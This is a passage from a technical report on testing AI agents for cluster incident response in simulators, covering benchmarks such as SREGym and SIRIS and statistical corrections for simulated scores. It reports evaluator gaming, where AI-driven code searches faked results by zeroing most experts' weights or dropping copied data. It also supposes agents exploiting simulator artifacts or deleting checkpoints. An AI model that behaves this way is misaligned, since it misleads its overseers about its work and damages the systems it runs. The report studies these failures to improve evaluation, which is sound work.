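| One machine per task | $163.87 | $160.74 | −1.9% |

All the errors are below 5%, which Chang and Venkataraman take as a sign of high fidelity. That is very good for predicting a bill, but not always reliable for choosing between schedulers. The simulator correctly ranks Eva first and separate machines last, but it puts Synergy ahead of Owl and Stratus, although Synergy actually cost slightly more than both. This puts two of the ten pairs in the wrong order. Neither mistake would cost much, since the real costs of these three schedulers were within about $2 of one another. Their real order could also be chance, since it comes from only one set of jobs.

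As with agents' scores, the simulator's errors can change the ranking only if they differ between schedulers. The simulator underestimated Synergy's cost by $4.63 and overestimated Owl's by $3.09. Together, these errors shifted the comparison by $7.72, which was enough to reverse the real order, in which Owl was $2.05 cheaper. Eva's lead of more than $20 over the next scheduler was too large for errors of this size to reverse.

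An average error of a few percent therefore does not show whether people can rely on a simulator to compare options. Its developers should also publish the error for each option, so that readers can check whether the errors differ by less than the options do.

The 5% figure also covers much smaller workloads than Eva's main result. In the tests on real machines, Eva reduced costs by 25% with 32 jobs and by 16% with 120 jobs, compared with running each task on its own machine. The main result, a 42% reduction, comes from a simulation of 6,274 jobs that was not compared with a real run. The larger saving is plausible because more jobs offer more ways to combine them. Chang and Venkataraman also removed failed jobs from the recorded workload, which is reasonable for a study of scheduling costs but means that the simulation does not test how a scheduler, or an agent, would cope with failures.

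### Searching for algorithms in a simulator

Researchers at Berkeley have applied the method behind AlphaEvolve to many other computer systems, an approach that *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) calls AI-driven research for systems. They usually test candidates in a simulator, partly because it can be orders of magnitude faster and partly because a real system's code is often too long for a language model to take in at once. A search of a hundred or more rounds typically takes a few hours and costs tens of dollars at most.

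One case study concerns spot instances, spare cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than normal ones but can be taken back by the provider at any time. Each job has a deadline, and each change of machine requires some setup time. The best published rule is designed to keep the job progressing steadily. If the job falls behind schedule, the rule selects any available spot machine, even one the provider will soon take back, so the job can lose a lot of time to repeated setups.

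In the follow-up paper, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), the search found a rule that tracks how long spot machines have recently lasted. The rule waits for a stable spot machine when there is time and switches to a normal machine when the deadline approaches. In the simulator, the rule met every deadline and saved 6% more on average than the published rule, and up to 35% more on individual traces. The search took about five hours and cost less than $30.

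To limit overfitting, in which a rule does well only on the cases used to develop it, the researchers gave the search feedback from only 30% of the traces and computed the final score on the full set. Scoring only the other 70% would have been a stricter test. In a separate experiment, rules developed on a single pattern of availability did worse on other patterns. More detailed feedback was not always better. Savings were 7.7% when the search saw only the total cost, 13.0% when it also saw the five worst cases, and 10.2% when it saw a full breakdown of every trace.

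Replaying traces should work fairly well for this problem, because one job hardly affects how many spare machines a cloud provider has. But recorded availability could become a poor guide if thousands of customers adopted the same rule, since they would all wait for stable machines and then request them at the same moment.

Other searches exploited the evaluator. One was meant to spread the work of an AI model's components, called experts, evenly over several GPUs. It achieved an excellent balance by assigning zero weight to 97% of the experts. Another was meant to copy data between clouds cheaply, and cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data. Cheng and colleagues found such tricks more common when the model writing the code could change the whole program than when it could edit only selected parts. They recommend limiting what the model can change and checking correctness as well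 as performance.

Both papers say that a simulator has to reproduce the behaviour that matters for the problem. The detail needed depends partly on which solutions the search might cover, and a search through hundreds of programs will include some that no engineer would have considered.

Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest checking candidates in stages, starting with a simple cost model, then using increasingly detailed simulators, an emulator and finally the real system. For a cluster agent, testing 100 versions on ten real 512-GPU incidents each would cost about $4.6 million to $6 million at the prices used earlier, while testing only three finalists would cost about $140,000 to $180,000. Later stages cannot bring back a good candidate that the first stage wrongly eliminated, so it would be sensible to send forward a few lower-ranked versions as well.

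Cheng and colleagues recommend these methods for changes that affect a small, separate part of a system, take few resources to test, and are easy to judge. Incident response on a training cluster meets none of these conditions very well.

### Whether language models notice when an error matters

As language models take over more of this research, they have to judge when to believe a simulator. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SIRIS* with a simulator of the systems that run language models for users. They introduced one error at a time into a copy of the simulator and treated the original as correct. The model being tested could read the faulty simulator's code, settings and predictions, and a description of the real system. It then had to choose the best of four designs for a given workload.

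In one problem, the first stage of processing a request happens on one GPU, and the second can either stay there or move to another. A move requires a data transfer. The faulty simulator gives every pair of GPUs its own connection, although transfers really have to share one. The following times are invented to show the effect:

| Workload | Stay | Move, faulty simulator | Move, correct simulator | Best design |
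|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short documents | 10 s | 7 s | 8 s | Move |
| Long documents | 10 s | 8 s | 13 s | Stay |

The faulty simulator recommends moving in both cases, and its time estimate is wrong in both, but the error changes the best decision only for long documents. Every problem in SIRIS belongs to a pair like this one, with the same designs, the same error and the same recommendation. A model that always trusts the simulator gets half of the problems right, and so does one that always picks another design that is correct in one problem of each pair. To solve both problems in a pair, a model has to work out how much the error matters.

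The test had 29 pairs and seven kinds of error. Hwang and colleagues ran 13 models from the GPT, Grok and Gemini families three times on each problem, which gave each model 87 attempts at a pair. The table shows some of the final results:

| Model | Correct when the recommendation was right | Correct when it was wrong | Average | Pairs solved, of 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 99% | 95% | 79 |
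| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79% | 93% | 86% | 65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77% | 56% | 67% | 37 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 37% | 66% | 32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82% | 45% | 63% | 30 |
| Grok 4.5 | 100% | 2% | 51% | 2 |
| Always trusting the simulator | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

Without a simulator, the models' average scores ranged from 20% to 37%, and guessing would give 25%. With the correct simulator, all 13 scored at least 90%. The faulty simulator therefore still helped every model, but only two could reliably tell when to overrule it.

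About a quarter of the answers that correctly identified the error still chose the wrong design. GPT-6.1 Sol found the error in nearly every case, and its most common mistake was then rejecting a recommendation that was right despite the error. Some human reviewers of simulations probably make the same mistake, since pointing out that a simulator ignores congestion is much easier than working out whether congestion would change the recommendation.

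After each first answer, the researchers asked the model to review its choice and name any simulator limitation that mattered. Across the 13 models, this review corrected 179 wrong answers and changed 50 correct answers to wrong ones, raising the share of correct answers from 58% to 63%. The effect varied a lot between models. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 answers and spoiled 10, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and spoiled 15. During the review, the models could also open files they had skipped, so the improvement did not come only from thinking again.

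A more specific instruction seems to help. In a smaller test, the researchers asked models to consider whether an error affected all the designs equally or some more than others, and whether it was enough to overturn the leading design's advantage. The number of pairs solved rose from 31 to 37 out of 60 in one batch and from 30 to 37 in another. Whether an error cancels out or changes the ranking would also be a sensible question for anyone, human or AI, who relies on a simulated cluster.

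The correct answers in SIRIS come from another simulator, so the scores do not measure how well the models would choose for real hardware. Hwang and colleagues checked a simulator's recommendations against real hardware only on a small scale, with four scheduling policies on two GPUs. For the delay before a response starts, the policy that the simulator recommended was also clearly the best on the real GPUs. For the total amount of text produced per second, the real measurements were too close to identify the best policy.

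A careful reader could also find these errors by comparing the simulator's code with the description of the system. Many of the errors that matter on a cluster can't be found this way. For example, Lablup's operators discovered their storage overload only when 60 machines started together, so no description written beforehand would have mentioned it.

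## AI agents tested on simulated operations incidents

Several benchmarks now test language-model agents on the work of an on-call engineer. A fault appears in running software, and the agent has to find the cause and often repair it. These benchmarks use cloud services rather than GPU clusters, but the work is much closer to a cluster agent's job than moving a robot arm or streaming video is. The scores depend heavily on which faults the developers stage and how they grade the answers. There is very little evidence on how well these scores predict performance in real incidents.

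### How a staged incident works

SREGym, the benchmark by Clark and colleagues, contains 90 problems. In one of them, a service in a small social network has the wrong network port. The test runs like this:

1. SREGym deploys the social network, which consists of many separate services, on Kubernetes and sends it artificial user traffic.
2. An injector changes the port of the service that handles users, so requests to it fail.
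3. The agent investigates. It can read metrics, logs and traces (records of the path that each request took through the services), and it can run commands that inspect or change the system.
4. The agent submits a written diagnosis.
5. The agent repairs the system and reports that it has finished. A program then checks the repair.

A language model grades each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions. Three concern the fault's location, three its mechanism (such as the exact wrong port), and three its scope, for example whether the diagnosis blames healthy components. A diagnosis needs seven "yes" answers to pass, so one that gets the location and scope right but the mechanism entirely wrong fails with six. A human expert independently graded 100 diagnoses and reached the same verdict as the model on 95.

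The older benchmarks AIOpsLab and ITBench grade agents differently. AIOpsLab scores agents separately on detecting, locating, explaining and repairing the fault in each incident. It compares diagnoses with fixed labels, and Clark and colleagues found that this kind of grading often marks correct answers wrong when their wording differs from the label. ITBench compares diagnoses with a map of how the failure spreads through the system. People have to draw this map by hand for every problem.

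### Scores with and without noise

Clark and colleagues tested two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Stratus, a specialized operations agent. Each agent had three runs of up to 30 minutes at every problem. The researchers then repeated the whole test with noise. Every five minutes, SREGym started two random disturbances, such as a crashing pod or dropped packets, which ended by themselves after two minutes. The table shows success rates without noise and then with it:

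| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

Every agent diagnosed fewer incidents correctly with noise than without it. Claude Code's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, or 27 of 270 runs, which is probably too large a drop to be chance.

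The agents' records suggest that this happened because they tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, whether it was injected noise or an odd feature of the application. In one problem, an invalid database password kept a service from logging in, but agents often blamed a low memory limit. In one run, the agent several times listed the command that had set the password among the possible causes, but still chose the memory limit.

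Noise mostly hurt repairs less than diagnoses, because an agent can see that a failure persists and try something else. The exception was Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which often ran out of time when there was noise. Retrying also let agents repair many systems they had misdiagnosed. Without noise, about 30% of successful repairs by Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 and about 20% of those by Claude Code followed a wrong diagnosis.

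Repeated repair attempts would be expensive on a training cluster. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. If each attempt restarted a job on 512 GPUs, the extra attempts would cost roughly $4,500 to $6,000 at the restart cost estimated earlier. SREGym's success rates do not account for such costs.

### Familiar and new kinds of failure

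Of the 90 problems, 34 come from AIOpsLab and ITBench, and 43 have similar faults in other applications or components. The remaining 13 contain kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack, such as failing hardware and faults that interact. The next table shows how often agents got both the diagnosis and the repair right, again without and then with noise:

| Agent and model | From older benchmarks (34) | Similar (43) | New kinds (13) |
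|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% → 45.1% | 58.9% → 44.2% | 17.9% → 10.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% → 52.0% | 70.5% → 56.6% | 28.2% → 48.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% → 51.0% | 61.2% → 50.4% | 15.4% → 17.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% → 27.5% | 32.6% → 30.2% | 10.3% → 12.8% |

Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63.7% on the older problems to 17.9% on the new kinds, and the other agents also did much worse. Having seen the older, public problems during training probably doesn't explain most of the drop, because the models did about as well on 43 new problems that were similar to the older ones.

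The scores on the new kinds of problem are imprecise because each comes from only 39 runs, three on each of 13 problems, and repeating a problem provides less information than running a different one. Even if the 39 runs counted as only 13, the drop for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 would be too large to attribute to chance.

The evidence for Claude Code is weaker. With noise, its successes on the new kinds of problems rose from 11 to 19, and it did almost as well on them as on the older problems. Noise should not make a fault easier to find. If the runs were independent, a change this large in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and the table contains 12 such comparisons. Chance is therefore a good explanation, and Claude Code's true success rate on the new kinds of problems is probably between 28% and 49%.

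None of the agents recognized SREGym's imitation of a failing disk, in which databases crash because they cannot read their files. In nine runs without noise, no diagnosis earned more than two of the nine points. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy load or the application's error handling. None suggested checking the disk, which is a bad sign. However, a more careful agent might have failed too, because the disk's own health records would presumably have looked normal in this simulation.

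The agents also struggled with metastable failures, in which a system stays in a bad state after the brief disturbance that caused it has ended. In one problem, a hotel-booking service gives up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. At 3,000 requests per second, a short spike in processor load makes requests time out. The retries can then raise the load to as many as 93,000 attempts per second, which keeps the service overloaded after the spike ends.

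SREGym's metastable problems combine an application fault, such as this retry rule, with a hidden resource constraint. Agents usually found the application fault but never identified both parts in the same run. Lablup's storage overload was similar in that no single part looked faulty.

### Later scores

Newer models have appeared since that study, and in October 2026 Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues reported in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that their company's agent had solved 100% of SREGym's problems end to end. Their chart is for SREGym-Lite, a smaller version, so the result is not directly comparable with Claude Code's 60.7% on the full set. The perfect score does suggest that SREGym-Lite can no longer distinguish among the best agents.

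Some of these problems do not require an agent. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that collects the cluster's state and lists possible causes with evidence. A fast, cheap model called Jev, which can only choose from supplied options, then picks the most likely cause. This approach passed 80 of 105 diagnoses on 21 SREGym-Lite faults, with a median time of 14.6 seconds. Several of the researchers also built SREGym, so they knew what evidence its faults leave behind. Still, the result suggests that many staged faults are easy to identify once the right data is collected.

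Agents do much worse on some other benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, worked with IBM on a new version of ITBench. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, and GPT-5.5 scored about 46%. This version penalizes a model for naming components other than the true cause, which may be one reason the scores are lower than on the ITBench problems in SREGym. Longer investigations did not necessarily help. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns.

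Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* tests models on 1,079 incidents in a system of 19 services. The best models found the root cause 25% of the time, and models named an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. Traversal is a vendor in this field, so it may benefit if general-purpose models look weak, just as Devin's developers benefit from a perfect score.

The best published results on these tests range from 25% to 100%. They cannot all be close to the success rate in production, and finding out which is closest requires results from real incidents.

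### Environments that a language model makes up

*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate the environment, because live software takes a lot of work to set up. The model's prompt describes the rules, the tools and the starting state, and whenever the agent calls a tool, the model writes the response. The benchmark has 382 tasks across 100 kinds of work, from hospital triage to running Linux servers. Someone could build a simulated cluster this way quite quickly.

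The agents' completion rates depended heavily on which model was the simulator. Eight agents completed an average of 67.9% of tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the worst simulator, although it was the best agent under all three.

The Gemini and Qwen simulators put 24 of the 28 pairs of agents in the same order, and Hu and colleagues conclude that a capable simulator gives reliable rankings. But two simulators can agree because they share the same errors, and neither ranking was compared with the agents' performance on real work. Agreement also seems to be weak evidence of a simulator's quality. According to the published scores, the GPT-5.2 simulator, which Hu and colleagues consider too faulty to rely on, agreed with the Gemini simulator on 21 of the 28 pairs.

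A faulty simulator can also fail an agent for acting correctly. In one task, the agent had to authorize the return of a damaged product. The GPT-5.2 simulator rejected the return because it compared the 2023 delivery date with a current date in 2026. The agent failed because of this check, which the task did not call for.

Hu and colleagues give two more examples, which are less convincing. In one, they blame the simulator for leaving a tier-2 specialist out of a staff list, but the published record shows that the agent had asked only for tier 3 and above. In the other, the simulator invented two empty hospital rooms, and the agent put a patient in one of them even though its instructions were to use the room that another patient had just left. Even the people who built the test can evidently find it hard to tell a simulator's errors from an agent's.

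Silent data problems also lowered success rates on the benchmark more than visible errors did. The average success rate of nine leading models fell from 67.5% to 62.6% when tools returned visible errors such as timeouts, and to 53.4% when tools returned incomplete or outdated data without warning. A cluster benchmark should therefore include missing and stale metrics as well as commands that return errors.

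For GPU clusters, the main weakness of this approach is probably consistency. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators model the logic of a job rather than its exact data. A language model simulating a stalled cluster would have to invent timings for hundreds of GPUs and make each healthy GPU's wait match the delay caused by the slow one. An ordinary program can calculate these timings easily.

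### Staged faults and real incident records

Researchers developing automatic diagnosis also rely heavily on staged or generated data. *RCAEval* (2024) contains 735 failures of 11 types from three microservice systems, and *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice System based on Causal Inference* (2024) compares methods on six synthetic datasets and four from test systems.

Data from staged faults could easily make a method look more accurate than it would be in real incidents. A staged fault typically starts abruptly, in one component, and is strong enough to notice, so a method that picks whichever component changed most would often be right. In a real incident, the component that changed most may be affected by a fault that started elsewhere. Measuring this effect would require testing the same methods on staged and natural faults in the same system, and such comparisons seem to be rare.

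Some companies test agents on records of real incidents. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, pairs each incident's known cause with a "world snapshot", an archive of the signals that were available at the time. The agent can query this archive but can't repair anything.

Datadog also built simulated investigations from past incidents and used them to train a model called Scout. Sugue (2026), in *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks*, reports that one version of Scout beat its base model on SREGym, so training in one simulator seems to have helped in another. Datadog also evaluated Scout on real alerts and says that it matched much more expensive models on its target scenarios. These company-reported results only compare Scout with other models. Calculating the gap between its simulated and real performance would require success rates on both kinds of incidents.

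Rachleff and colleagues report that Devin Oncall handled 50% of incidents entirely on its own at one customer, AngelList, compared with 100% on the benchmark. The two rates come from different incidents, and some of AngelList's may have needed a permission or a business decision that no agent could supply. The vendor also chose to publish AngelList's results, so the rate at other customers could be lower.

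### How GPU clusters differ

*Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) attributes the distinctive reliability problems of training clusters to densely packed GPUs, very fast links between them and jobs that run for weeks. SREGym's applications have none of these features.

Cloud services mostly handle separate requests, so if one copy of a service fails, others can often continue. An agent can also use traces of which service called which to follow an error back towards its source. But in a synchronized training job, a stall looks the same on every GPU, and ordinary Kubernetes commands reveal little about the specialized networks that connect GPUs. An agent that is good at reading Kubernetes logs may therefore lack the most important skill, which is tracing a stall to its source.

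Reading data is also harder on a large cluster. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 10,000 GPUs produce 6 to 60 GB of raw records about GPU operations every minute. Their system compresses these records about 3,700-fold before comparing GPUs. An agent would have to work mostly from such summaries and could fail because a summary left out the relevant detail.

More detailed profiling can slow training by 5% to 30% or more, and it may distort the behaviour the agent is trying to observe. On 512 GPUs, an hour of profiling with a 30% slowdown would waste about $420 to $540 of GPU time. In SREGym, an agent can inspect anything it chooses, and doing so only takes time.

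The test systems are also small. The largest application in SREGym has 40 services, while large companies run thousands. None of these benchmarks could reproduce a fault that depends on scale, such as Lablup's storage overload.

### No direct comparison so far

No published study appears to have tested the same agents on matched incidents in both a simulated and a real GPU cluster, though a brief search could miss one, and a company may have run such a test privately. Salpekar and colleagues injected failures at Meta, which shows that the real-cluster part of such a study is feasible, but they were testing a diagnostic tool rather than an agent. The comparison with real hardware in SIRIS involved scheduling policies on two GPUs.

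Scores on harder simulated tests are only indirect evidence of a gap between simulated and real performance. Stratus's drop from 63.7% on familiar faults to 17.9% on unfamiliar ones was measured entirely in simulation. It shows that success on familiar faults does not carry over to unfamiliar ones, but predicting a real success rate would also require knowing how common each kind is. Stratus would solve about 59% of real incidents if unfamiliar faults made up 10% of them, and about 41% if they made up half.

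That calculation assumes that each staged fault is exactly as hard as its real counterpart. Real incidents may be harder, with more components, more misleading alerts and more serious consequences. They may also be easier, because a company's own cluster may have repair guides, records of past incidents and monitoring that engineers have improved for years, all of which a newly deployed test application lacks. Clark and colleagues regard a high SREGym score as necessary but not sufficient for giving an agent access to production systems. This seems a sensible precaution, but nobody has yet shown that agents with higher scores on such benchmarks do better on real GPU clusters.

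## Correcting simulated scores with a few runs on real clusters

A company that owns a training cluster can do its own paired tests by running its agent on a few real incidents, reproducing them in the simulator, and using the differences to correct the agent's simulated score. Few developers do this, even in robotics, where Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether a robot program that passes in simulation also passes on hardware. The statistics are fairly simple, though, and they show when a simulator is too poor to help.

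### The estimator

Let f(x) be the agent's simulated result on incident x and Y(x) its real result, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The real result always equals the simulated one plus the difference between them, so the same is true of the averages:

E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f]

A developer can estimate E[f] from a large number N of cheap simulated runs. Estimating E[Y − f] takes paired tests, but a small number n may be enough:

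estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Y(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)]

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces SureSim, a method based on this formula. Statisticians call the approach prediction-powered inference, because the simulated results serve as predictions of the real ones. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that survey statisticians already had the same formula and called it the "difference estimator".

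The simulator does not have to be accurate. If it overrates the agent by 20 points, that error raises the first term by 20 points and lowers the second by the same amount. What its errors do affect is precision:

(standard error)² = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

The squared standard error from real runs alone would be Var(Y)/n. With many simulated runs, Var(f)/N is close to zero, so the correction helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. That depends on whether the simulator predicts which incidents this agent will solve. A high SRCC does not show this, because it compares average scores across agents.

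The estimate is right on average only if both sets of incidents are random samples of the real incidents the company expects, in the proportions in which they occur. Twenty incidents chosen because they were easy to stage are not a random sample. The developer also has to choose the paired incidents without looking at their results, and must not have tuned the simulator on them.

### SureSim's robot experiments

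Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up small objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. They had about 120 real objects and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the additional simulations, they took up to 2,100 models from an existing collection. Scores ranged from 0 for no grasp to 1 for completing the task, with partial credit in between. Each analysis used 60 paired trials, and they averaged the results over 100 random draws.

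| Experiment | Correlation between simulated and real scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose model, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| Same model, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the third experiment, the robot's average real score was 0.98, so there were hardly any failures to predict, and the simulated scores only added noise. A very reliable cluster agent would cause the same problem.

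The variances in the first experiment suggest a saving of nearly half, but SureSim saved less, probably because its confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials and assume only that scores lie between 0 and 1. This guarantee widens the intervals more for the corrected scores, which have a wider range than the real ones.

The researchers reduced the noise by simulating 20 slightly different starting positions for each real one and averaging the results. A cluster developer could likewise simulate each paired incident 20 times and use the agent's average pass rate as f(x).

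The second experiment also shows why the sampling assumption matters. The simulated score averaged 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the additional ones. The formula would estimate the real score at about 0.78, although the robot averaged 0.825 on the real objects. That estimate is fair only if the additional objects are typical of those the robot will handle.

### A worked cluster estimate

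Suppose an agent passes 80% of 1,000 simulated incidents. The company also runs it on 20 incidents in both the simulator and the real cluster, and it passes 15 in the simulator and 11 on the real cluster. The difference is (11 − 15)/20, or −20 percentage points, so the agent's estimated pass rate on the real cluster is 60%.

The real runs alone would give 55%. The estimate is higher because the 20 paired incidents seem to have been slightly harder than average. In the simulator, the agent passed 75% of them, compared with 80% of the full set.

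The standard error depends on how the simulated and real results match up, which the totals do not show. Here are two possibilities:

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both | 11 | 8 |
| Passed only in the simulator | 4 | 7 |
| Passed only on the real cluster | 0 | 3 |
| Failed both | 5 | 2 |
| Variance of the differences | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 9 points | 15 points |
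| Standard error from the real runs alone | 11 points | 11 points |

In the first case, the correction is worthwhile. Matching its precision with real runs alone would take about 30 runs, and the ten extra runs would cost roughly $46,000 to $60,000 on 512 GPUs at the prices used earlier. The corrected estimate is still imprecise, with an approximate 95% interval from 42% to 78%. In the second case, the simulator makes the estimate worse, and the company would do better to ignore the simulator.

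More simulated runs would hardly help. In the first case, increasing them from 1,000 to 100,000 would reduce the standard error only from 9.0 to 8.9 points. To reduce it to 5 points, the company would need about 68 paired incidents, or 99 real runs if it didn't use a simulator.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which introduces a robot benchmark called MetaFine, reports a test with nearly the same numbers. For each of two robot models, it compares three separate sets of 20 paired runs, combined with 1,000 simulated ones, against a reference of 300 real runs:

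| Robot model | Success in each set of 20 real runs | Corrected estimates | Success in 300 real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The correction reduced the largest error from 10 points to 6 for one model and from 5.3 to 3.3 for the other. Some of this improvement was probably luck, because the corrected estimates had a standard deviation of less than 3 points, while even two disagreements in the same direction among 20 pairs would imply a standard error of nearly 7. Three sets per model are also too few to measure the spread well.

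### Giving the simulator less weight

The formula above relies on the simulator fully. A more flexible version gives it a weight λ:

estimate = Ȳ + λ (f̄_N − f̄_n)

Ȳ is the average real result, f̄_N the average over the large simulated set, and f̄_n the simulated average on the paired incidents. A weight of 0 ignores the simulator, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The weight with the lowest variance is

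λ* = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)]

and the squared standard error is then

(Var(Y)/n) · (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between the simulated and real results. This is the method of control variates, a standard technique for reducing random error in computer calculations. If the correlation is zero, the best weight is zero and the simulator does no harm.

For the two versions of the cluster example:

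| Weight | Few disagreements: estimate and standard error | Many disagreements: estimate and standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (real runs only) | 55% ± 11.1 | 55% ± 11.1 |
| 0.5, fixed in advance | 57.5% ± 8.9 | 57.5% ± 12.4 |
| 1 (full correction) | 60% ± 9.0 | 60% ± 15.2 |
| Best weight, fitted to the 20 pairs | 58.6% ± 8.6 | 54.7% ± 11.1 |

The fitted weight is 0.72 in the first case and slightly below zero in the second, so fitting it nearly eliminates the harm. The last row is somewhat optimistic because it ignores the error from fitting the weight to the same 20 pairs.

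Mani and colleagues calculated the effect of this error. One remedy is to split the pairs in half, use each half to choose the weight for the other, and average the two estimates. With 20 pairs and a useless simulator, the standard error would then be about 11.7 points instead of 11.1, still far below 15.2. For normally distributed scores, the split version beats real data alone only if the correlation exceeds about 0.35. Without splitting, the threshold is 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.24.

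Other data can require more pairs than these thresholds suggest. In an experiment with protein data, the predictions correlated at 0.81 with the true values, but the split version needed at least 20 labelled examples to do better than a plain average. Mani and colleagues also show that without splitting, the usual confidence interval is always narrower than the one from real data alone, even when the estimate is worse. A company should therefore split its pairs, or set a cautious weight beforehand based on earlier agents.

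*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied control variates to self-driving cars. Its simulator reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives, so each simulated scene has a real counterpart. To estimate the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, *Sim2Val* combined 138 paired scenes with 781 simulated ones. This reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without the simulator, the same precision would have required 807 real scenes.

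Cluster developers should not expect a correlation as high as the 0.995 in that test. The distance to the nearest vehicle probably depends mostly on the traffic in the recording, which is the same in both versions, and a distance also carries more information than a pass or a failure. With a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues got a correlation of 0.07, and the variance fell by only 0.3%. Training a small model on some of the pairs to predict the real result raised the reduction to about 6%.

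Badithela and colleagues criticize Sim2Val's confidence intervals because they can be too narrow when there are few pairs. In their tests on artificial data, the intervals sometimes missed the true value more often as the number of simulated runs grew. SureSim's intervals are often wider but do not have this problem, so they are safer for decisions about production.

### What the correction misses

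A small set of paired runs will usually miss rare failures. If an agent deletes the only good checkpoint in 1% of real incidents but never in the simulator, there is an 82% chance that 20 paired runs will include no deletion. The results can be especially misleading if all 20 pairs agree. The formula then gives a standard error of 1.3 points, which reflects only the simulated runs, but a disagreement rate of up to about 14% is compatible with 20 agreements.

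More pairs would make the average more precise, but an average doesn't show how much damage each failure does. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates average performance and may not capture safety-critical concerns. Developers have to test destructive actions separately, and it would be wise to block the worst ones unless a human approves them.

The correction also applies only to the agent that took part in the paired tests. Suppose a second agent scores 90% in the simulator by restarting machines one after another. Applying the first agent's 20-point correction would suggest a real success rate of 70%, but the actual rate could easily be 30%, because the second agent relies on a different simulator artifact.

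Comparing two agents takes many more runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, notes that the methods for combining small hardware tests with large simulations do not address comparisons between robot controllers. A developer can still subtract one corrected score from the other, but the difference includes the error in both scores. If each agent had a 20% rate of one-way disagreement, about 150 pairs per agent would be needed for a 10-point difference to equal two standard errors. On 512 GPUs, those pairs would cost about $690,000 to $900,000 per agent.

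Graded scores can reduce these numbers. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, cites a method that established a difference in 18 trials using a continuous score, where pass-or-fail scoring would have needed 80. A cluster agent could receive partial credit for finding the right machine, removing it and resuming training. But the company would then be estimating average progress, so an agent that always finds the fault but never fixes it could score fairly well.

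Paired runs on two machines correct the simulated score towards the agent's performance on two machines, so they cannot show how it would handle faults that appear only at larger scale, such as Lablup's storage overload. If such faults made up 10% of incidents and the agent's corrected success rate on the rest was 60%, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 54% to 64%, even before counting random error. Reporting that range would be more accurate than applying the 60% to all incidents.

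### A staged sequence for cluster agents

A practical approach would start with cheap simulation, continue on a small live cluster and end with a few runs at full scale. The table separates established practice in other fields from what is only a proposal for clusters:

| Stage | Established elsewhere | Proposal for cluster agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulation | Driving developers search for failures in simulation before track tests, and systems researchers filter candidates with simulators | Run every agent on 1,000 or more incidents, in the proportions found in the operator's records |
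| Small live cluster | Carmakers use test tracks, and operators inject faults into real machines | Run about 100 paired incidents on two machines and correct the simulated score |
| Selected large-scale runs | Carmakers test on public roads after the track | Run about 20 randomly chosen incidents on 512 GPUs, plus a few that occur only at scale |
| Rechecking | Vehicle regulators require monitoring after release | Collect new pairs for every new generation of the agent |

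Control variates and the difference estimator are long-established statistical methods, while SureSim and Sim2Val are recent research. Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole sequence on a GPU cluster, so the run counts in the table are only rough suggestions.

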